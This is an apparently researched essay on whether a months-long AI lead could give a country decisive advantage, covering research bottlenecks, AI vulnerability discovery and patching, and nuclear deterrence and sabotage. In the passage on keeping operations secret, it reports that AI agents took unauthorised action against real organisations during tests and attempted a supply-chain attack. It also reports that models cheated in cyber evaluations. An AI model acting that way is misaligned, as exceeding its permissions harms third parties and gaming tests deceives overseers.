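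Mowshowitz adds that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but METR's result doesn't establish that. If the pace of progress doubles once and then holds steady, growth is still exponential. In the earlier example, if both countries' doubling times fell from four months to two, a four-month lead would grow from a factor of two to a factor of four and stop there. Continuing acceleration would require the pace to keep rising, and one year of data from one firm is too little to tell whether it is. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

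### What could slow the research down?

Anthropic's staff told METR in informal polls that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because helping individuals is different from speeding up a company. A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI did 55 percent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would move about twice as fast. Even if that 55 percent took no time at all, the speedup would be only 2.2 times. The Decoder reports that people reviewing code have already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

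The computing power needed for experiments may be a harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs the other 10 percent. A million AI researchers might have plenty of ideas and still have to wait for the same chips to test them. Nobody has yet shown how much adding researchers can make up for having fewer chips, and the one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues describe was inconclusive.

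AI may also speed up only part of the work, which would cause a spurt of growth instead of lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power needed for that process, training would still need half as much as before. Efficiency would have doubled once, and any further progress would have to come from the other process.

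Forethought recognises these limits but thinks there is a lot of room for improvement. By one rough measure, language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people. Forethought also expects AI researchers to get much more out of each experiment by designing it better and analysing the results in more detail. In March 2025 it put the chance of self-sustaining progress from software alone at roughly even. Cunningham's later estimate is below the threshold, but not by much, so it gives little reason to raise or lower those odds.

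METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and said it had little confidence in the conclusion.

A shortage of chips would not necessarily shrink the leader's advantage, because it would slow Chinese firms more than American ones for as long as the Chinese firms had fewer chips. The leader could also use the extra revenue from its better models to buy more chips for training the next ones. This feedback loop is slower than the one in software because it requires building chips and power stations, but it could last longer.

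### Turning the lead into weapons and factories

If AI brought a century of progress in ten years, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of progress at the old speed. That is as long as Germany's lead in ballistic missiles, which did not change the war. To turn seven months into even 20 years, the low end of the coalition's lead over Iraq, the leader would have to advance about 34 times as fast as usual in weapons, not just in AI.

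Forethought expects a century of progress in a decade partly because overall progress is an average across many fields. Mathematics and computer simulation could advance very quickly even if drug trials took as long as they do now. This is a reasonable reply for technology in general but a weaker one for war, because a new theorem doesn't make up for a missile that still needs flight tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, but much more slowly at others. A country could then be far ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead in everything else.

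Armed forces also have to build what AI designs. The F-117 took almost six years to go from its first test aircraft to operational service. AI might cut the design time to days, but factories would still have to make the parts and pilots would have to learn to fly the aircraft. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows how much such obstacles would slow the leader down. But he argues that a decisive advantage would not require miraculous inventions, and that an enormous number of AI scientists would find ways around many of the obstacles.

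His main answer to the problem of production is that robots could build factories that make more robots, so industry could grow without waiting for human workers. Forethought expects this too, but it compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots in early 2025 to that of "an extremely drunk person". People would have to help build the first capable robots, so it expects a fairly gradual start.

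Aschenbrenner suggests that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year and that within a decade the leader's economy would be far larger than the others. But a head start gives the leader much less of an advantage in industry than in software. If both countries' robot industries grew by 30 percent a year, a seven-month lead would make the leader's only about 17 percent larger. If both doubled every year, the leader's would still be only 50 percent larger. To pull far ahead, the leader would have to grow faster than its rival for years.

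The rival might well grow faster than the first country. Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024 that China had built new electricity capacity in the previous decade roughly equal to the United States' total capacity. If China obtained the same AI seven months later, by its own work or by theft, it could start with a larger industrial base and build faster.

The leader might also choose to use up most of its lead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead to take, say, six extra months for safety work if its AI becomes difficult to control. That would reduce a seven-month lead to one month.

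A lead of months is therefore unlikely to give a country a decisive advantage if that advantage depends on factory production. Some uses of AI, such as hacking, would not need factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that a country with the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down the armed forces of a rival without them by hacking. That is a large claim, but a short lead is most likely to be enough in hacking, because a program costs almost nothing to copy and a small team can use it as soon as it works.

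## Does AI that finds software vulnerabilities already give its holder a head start?

AI models can now find serious flaws in widely used software and take over small simulated networks without human help. American firms had such models months before Chinese firms released anything as good. Finding software flaws is the current use of AI most like wartime codebreaking, because the advantage lasts only until the other side finds the weakness and fixes it.

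### How long does a secret flaw stay useful?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the developers meant to prevent, such as reading private files or taking control of the computer. A vulnerability the developers don't know about is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it. Once the developers find out, they can write a correction, called a patch, which protects each computer whose owner installs it.

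A software flaw can stay exploitable for longer than a broken cipher, because nobody can order every hospital and power company in the world to update its software, as the German navy could have ordered all its U-boats to change their ciphers. Keeping a flaw secret is also riskier, because rival governments often run the same programs, whereas Britain did not depend on Enigma for its own messages. If the United States says nothing about a flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, American servers stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

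Attackers and defenders do the same work to find a flaw. The attacker then writes an exploit, which takes advantage of the flaw, while the defender writes a patch. A model that is good at finding flaws helps both. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

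In the past, a government that found a software vulnerability could hope to use it for years. AI models can now find old vulnerabilities quickly, so each one will probably stay usable for less time, but the owner of the best model can replace the ones it loses.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 computers to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack alone. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

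A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

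These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A success rate of 3 in 10 is also less useful to a real attacker, because the first failure may alert the defenders.

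In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some of the successes may overstate the models' skill. But the results may also understate it, because AISI limited how much text a model could process in each attempt, and the results were still improving at the limit.

### Who was allowed to use Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. It was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials.

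In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, some of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It still withheld the model from everyone else because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In October it widened its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its latest models, including Mythos 5.1. OpenAI restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model in a similar way.

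Anthropic reported on 22 May that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Epoch AI found that 21 large software organisations together published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before the announcement. Part of that rise may come from people looking harder.

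Anthropic's ratings of these flaws' severity look too high. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings of open-source flaws with those the software's maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that high. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but he took the figures from Anthropic's public records. He also thinks AI tools are very useful for finding flaws.

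### How soon can others do the same?

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness, but on the 32-step attack it matched only a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on the attack.

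AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of 4 to 7 months means the leader's models can complete tasks roughly two to three times as long. But neither Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict when one would.

Part of the answer came within days. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it could finish the 32-step attack, though only once in ten attempts. (CAISI is the American government's centre for testing AI.)

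| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best American models tested by July 2026 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3, which succeeded once, came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its average was closer to that of Opus 4.6, a model five months older. It did much worse at writing exploits. When given 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, it never gained full control, while the best American models did so for 20 of them on average. The American lead was therefore shorter for occasional success than for reliable success, and an attacker who must not fail needs a reliable model.

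Open-weight models matter more to criminals than to powerful governments. AISI estimated that one attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. A government can pay skilled hackers, and it might have a better unreleased model or steal one. The lag of 4 to 7 months is only a rough guide to how long the United States has before China's government catches up.

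### Is that long enough to fix the software?

People who find a flaw customarily give the developers 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. Both periods are shorter than a lag of 4 to 7 months. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, which is also shorter. But the programme was then only six weeks old, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so the average presumably leaves out the flaws that would take longest.

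Later figures are less encouraging. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for open-source software of all severities on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |

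The second date is almost seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the upper end of AISI's estimated lag. Maintainers had only just received some of the 5,087 reports, so the 12 percent figure slightly understates how quickly they patch. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only about two-fifths of that first batch in more than five months.

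The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some patches that developers release without an announcement. The May total may also count some flaws twice, because Anthropic found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them in November (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Garrity found worse problems in an earlier version of the dashboard, which reported 421 patches when the detailed record showed only 202. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic expected people to trust its data without seeing the details.

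Human work limits how quickly flaws get fixed. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those as real. Someone then has to write a report, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that own their code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

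A patch also does nothing until people install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have. A few months is probably enough for a browser maker that can update its users' browsers automatically, but it is not enough for software that volunteers maintain or for factory and hospital machines that their owners seldom update.

### Does the head start favour defenders?

For now, the firms with the best models choose who uses them, and they have chosen defenders. Defenders can also check new code before anyone runs it, which attackers usually can't do. In time this could leave few flaws to find, and Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage.

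Attacks often need several flaws in sequence, which also helps defenders. Mythos Preview had to combine several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. If defenders have fixed a random 80 percent of all flaws, the chance that five particular ones all remain is about 1 in 3,000.

An attacker with many flaws to choose from can benefit from the same arithmetic. Suppose a state knows 20 flaws, any one of which would get it into a network. If defenders have again fixed 80 percent of flaws at random, the chance that they have fixed all 20 is about 1 percent. An attacker also doesn't have to check thousands of reports or wait for volunteers, so its conversion time is short. Defence is more like electrification, since thousands of maintainers and millions of users each have to act.

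Patches also help a country's rivals. A repair to Linux protects Chinese servers as well as American ones, and removes a flaw that American spies might have wanted to use. The United States therefore can't keep most of the defensive benefit to itself, but a state that uses its lead to attack can keep its advantage until someone notices.

The head start probably favours defenders where one company owns the code and can update it quickly, and state attackers where patches arrive late. Which effect matters more depends on whether the networks a state most wants to enter are patched late. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem of late patches. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it offered $35 million in free use of Claude to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, partly by patching flaws. That should do more to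 speed up writing patches than installing them.

### Has any country gained from it yet?

AISI's simulations are evidence of what models can do under favourable conditions, and the counts of patched flaws are evidence that defenders have used models on real software, but neither measures a gain over a rival country. The most concrete benefit in Anthropic's May update is that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which is useful but has little strategic value. AISI's small networks also did not resemble the isolated, closely guarded systems that control nuclear weapons.

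A government that used an AI model that finds software vulnerabilities to steal a rival's secrets would try to hide it, as Britain hid its codebreaking for decades after the Second World War. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that no government has done this.

Such an operation could also be hard to keep secret because AI agents may act without permission. AISI has disclosed that in one of its routine cyber tests, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain, and found that GPT-6 Astra did similar things in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The British protected Ultra by forbidding attacks that might reveal it, and a state that relies on AI agents would need them to obey the same kind of order.

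## Could a lead in AI overcome a rival's nuclear weapons?

In 1945 no other country had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate against an American attack. A country that gets far ahead in AI today will probably face rivals that have them. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Russia has about 4,400 available for use, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

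A country's total number of warheads matters less than how many it could still use after an enemy attacked first. These are its second-strike forces. If they can destroy even a few of the attacker's cities, attacking first is close to suicide.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that second-strike forces limit what any lead in AI can achieve. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, they said that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's wealth but still can't make it give up what it cares about most. This is good evidence about the limits of wealth, but AI could be different if it removed the nuclear threat itself. They say it might do so by helping an attacker destroy all the weapons, by cutting off the order to fire them, or by stopping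 the missiles in flight.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile silos stay in one place, so an attacker can aim at them in advance. Submarines and missiles on trucks are harder to destroy because the attacker has to find all of them at the same moment.

Modern submarines are very hard to hear, and shipping keeps making the oceans noisier. AI might help find them by combining weak signals from thousands of sensors. These could include underwater microphones, magnetic detectors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up a moving submarine's wake. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) also suggests satellites with lasers, which could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. He thinks satellites would detect submarines only briefly, so underwater drones would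 have to follow them.

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The next ten years would then bring a century of progress. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines went on its first patrol, submarine detection would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected by the time that submarine retired.

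Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold increase. They avoid predicting when AI will reach any particular ability, and they report that scientists disagree about how much it will speed up research. They have in mind real research on superconductors, which make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors but need intense cooling. AI might help find materials that work at higher temperatures and would be easier to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed such a discovery. In the scenario, only sensing speeds up, whereas AI might also help designers make submarines quieter. A navy would also have to build the new sensors and put them in the sea.

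Winter-Levy doubts that AI can make the oceans transparent. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles for submarines, and most underwater drones can't stay out for long. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay in protected waters near home, as the Soviet Delta submarines did. He cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

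Mobile missiles look like an easier problem for AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a model on. In unclassified studies, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so it doesn't need the exact location. AI helps by making that area smaller.

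Suppose a launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction. An hour after a satellite sees it, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI cuts the delay between sighting and strike to six minutes, the circle shrinks to about 50 square kilometres. But if the launcher drives twice as fast, the circle becomes four times as large. The defender can also hang netting over roads and build decoys, and in a war it could shoot down satellites.

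Most of these countermeasures don't require AI as good as the attacker's, so a rival could fall behind in AI and still protect its missiles. AI may also help a country hide its missiles. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests using it to insert false images into a satellite feed or to run underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

### Could AI make missile defence affordable?

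An attacker with good missile defences would not have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons, because it could shoot down the few that were launched in return. But at present, a defender has less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and the enemy can add cheap decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

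Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could change this by making weapons cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can afford more missiles than the defender can stop. Pimpale expects AI to do most of the design and paperwork that make military equipment expensive. If that cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the country with the better AI could put tens of thousands of them in orbit and shoot down any missiles its first strike had missed.

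His own figures don't support a hundredfold cut, from $10 million to $100,000. He predicts roughly a tenfold one, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even that looks optimistic. Research, development and administration made up about half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examined, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which he also expects, but production needs materials and technicians as well as engineers.

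### Disrupting the order to retaliate

A country can't retaliate if its leaders don't know about an attack or can't reach their forces. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts, but it can't help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit.

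Hacking is the more plausible danger, since AI models are already good at finding flaws in software. Even a short disruption to the rival's network could give the attacker time to find submarines and mobile launchers. But the hackers would need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time, and a country that discovered them might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. They also couldn't test their program on the real network, so they would have to practise on a copy built from whatever they knew about some of the most secret systems in the world.

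Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister telling its commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia reportedly still maintains it.

### Would destroying 99 percent be enough?

If an attacker destroyed 95 percent of China's 620 warheads, 31 would be left. If it had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each warhead, its chance of destroying all 620 would be about 0.2 percent (0.99^620).

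| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average left of China's 620 | Chance that China has none left | Average left of Russia's 4,400 | Chance that Russia has none left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 31 | Almost zero | 220 | Almost zero |
| 99 percent | 6 | 0.2 percent | 44 | Almost zero |
| 99.9 percent | 0.6 | 54 percent | 4 | 1 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 0.06 | 94 percent | 0.4 | 64 percent |

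Missile defence would improve these odds. If it stopped nine out of ten surviving warheads, a 99 percent strike would be as good as a 99.9 percent strike without missile defence. Even then, the attacker would face a nearly even chance of losing at least one city to a Chinese warhead.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. Warheads share submarines, storage sites and commanders. If the attacker had a 10 percent chance of disabling China's command network for long enough to destroy every warhead, its chance of complete success would be at least 10 percent instead of 0.2 percent. In the extreme case, the warheads would either all be destroyed or all survive, so a 99 percent chance of destroying each one would also be a 99 percent chance of destroying them all.

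The attack can also fail if the attacker's AI repeats the same mistake. A type of decoy that fools it once may fool it every time and save a whole class of launchers.

China may be more exposed to a surprise attack than one would expect from the size of its arsenal. Analysts think it stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has deployed 34 at most. An attacker that could destroy the storage sites, or block the roads out of them, would have far fewer weapons left to find and destroy. But China could move warheads to its missiles in a crisis, and it is developing an early-warning system that could let it launch missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived.

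Experts disagree about whether a strike that destroyed nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons would be worth anything. Most academic specialists think it would not, because a handful of nuclear explosions would be a disaster that no political gain could justify. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed them, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think even a 95 percent effective strike would leave the stakes unchanged. The American government has long held instead that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, a view known as damage limitation.

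Damage limitation could matter even if nobody launched an attack. If both sides believed that the AI leader would suffer much less in a nuclear war, the leader's threats might become more credible. Kroenig makes a similar argument about larger arsenals. A lead in AI could therefore give a country some bargaining power well before it made a disarming strike possible.

The attacker would also have to trust its own estimate. Nobody can rehearse a strike on every submarine, launcher and command post in another country, so an AI model's estimate of 99 percent would rest on simulations and partial tests. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it, and then risk the country on it. American leaders chose not to attack the Soviet Union when it could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a leader today would risk far more.

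### What if AI improves very quickly?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument depends on rivals having time to adapt. They admit that very fast progress in AI could leave a country's weapons vulnerable until it took countermeasures. The American lead in quiet submarines made Soviet missile submarines vulnerable for a time in the same way.

Sensors across the ocean and interceptors in orbit would take years to build, and rivals would see them. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation only in 2028. China, now about seven months behind in AI, would probably have similar models long before the system was finished.

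Better analysis of data the United States already collects is more worrying. A new AI model could start finding mobile launchers in existing satellite images within weeks, and China might not know. As with codebreaking, secrecy would make the advantage last longer. The armed forces would still have to test the model and plan a strike around it, and Winter-Levy expects this to take much longer than the technical breakthrough.

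Countries may react before AI can overcome their nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that AI able to locate missile submarines reliably could make a country less confident that it could retaliate. The country might then build more warheads or let junior officers decide when to fire them. It might also drive its missile launchers faster, which would make accidents more likely. These measures would help preserve deterrence but could make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

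### Would a rival wait?

According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but if AI threatens deterrence, rivals will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back.

Pruet and colleagues explain why the speed of AI progress affects whether a country that is behind attacks or waits. If AI brings benefits gradually, the country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, attacking early may look safer. A country that believes it has time to respond is therefore less likely to attack, even if it is wrong.

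Such a country could attack the AI project itself. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, discuss this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that the major powers may soon deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that could give one of them dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They say they are describing a situation that may already be forming, not recommending attacks.

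*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate. A country might begin by hacking its rival or corrupting the rival's models, then destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. If each side expected sabotage, both might hold back, but each would need to be able to see what the other was doing and stop it.

A rival's superintelligent AI may be very hard to detect. The Modern War Institute article points out that it is unlikely to produce any sign like the fallout that revealed the first Soviet atomic test. OpenAI and Anthropic already use models internally before releasing them, so a country might act too late or attack a project that was no threat.

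Pimpale argues that sabotage works only if it comes early, because later the leader will already have trained the models that matter. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. But the earlier a country acts, the weaker its evidence that the project is dangerous, and the harder it is to justify the risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI firms became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which would make deterrence very unstable. Pimpale thinks physical attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war.

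The United States has second-strike nuclear forces, so China could credibly threaten a missile attack on American data centres only if it feared American AI more than American nuclear weapons. It has little reason to fear AI more as long as it trusts its own arsenal to survive. Covert hacking is a more credible threat because it carries less risk. It could be useful without destroying a project, since a delay of a few months could be enough to erase a seven-month lead.
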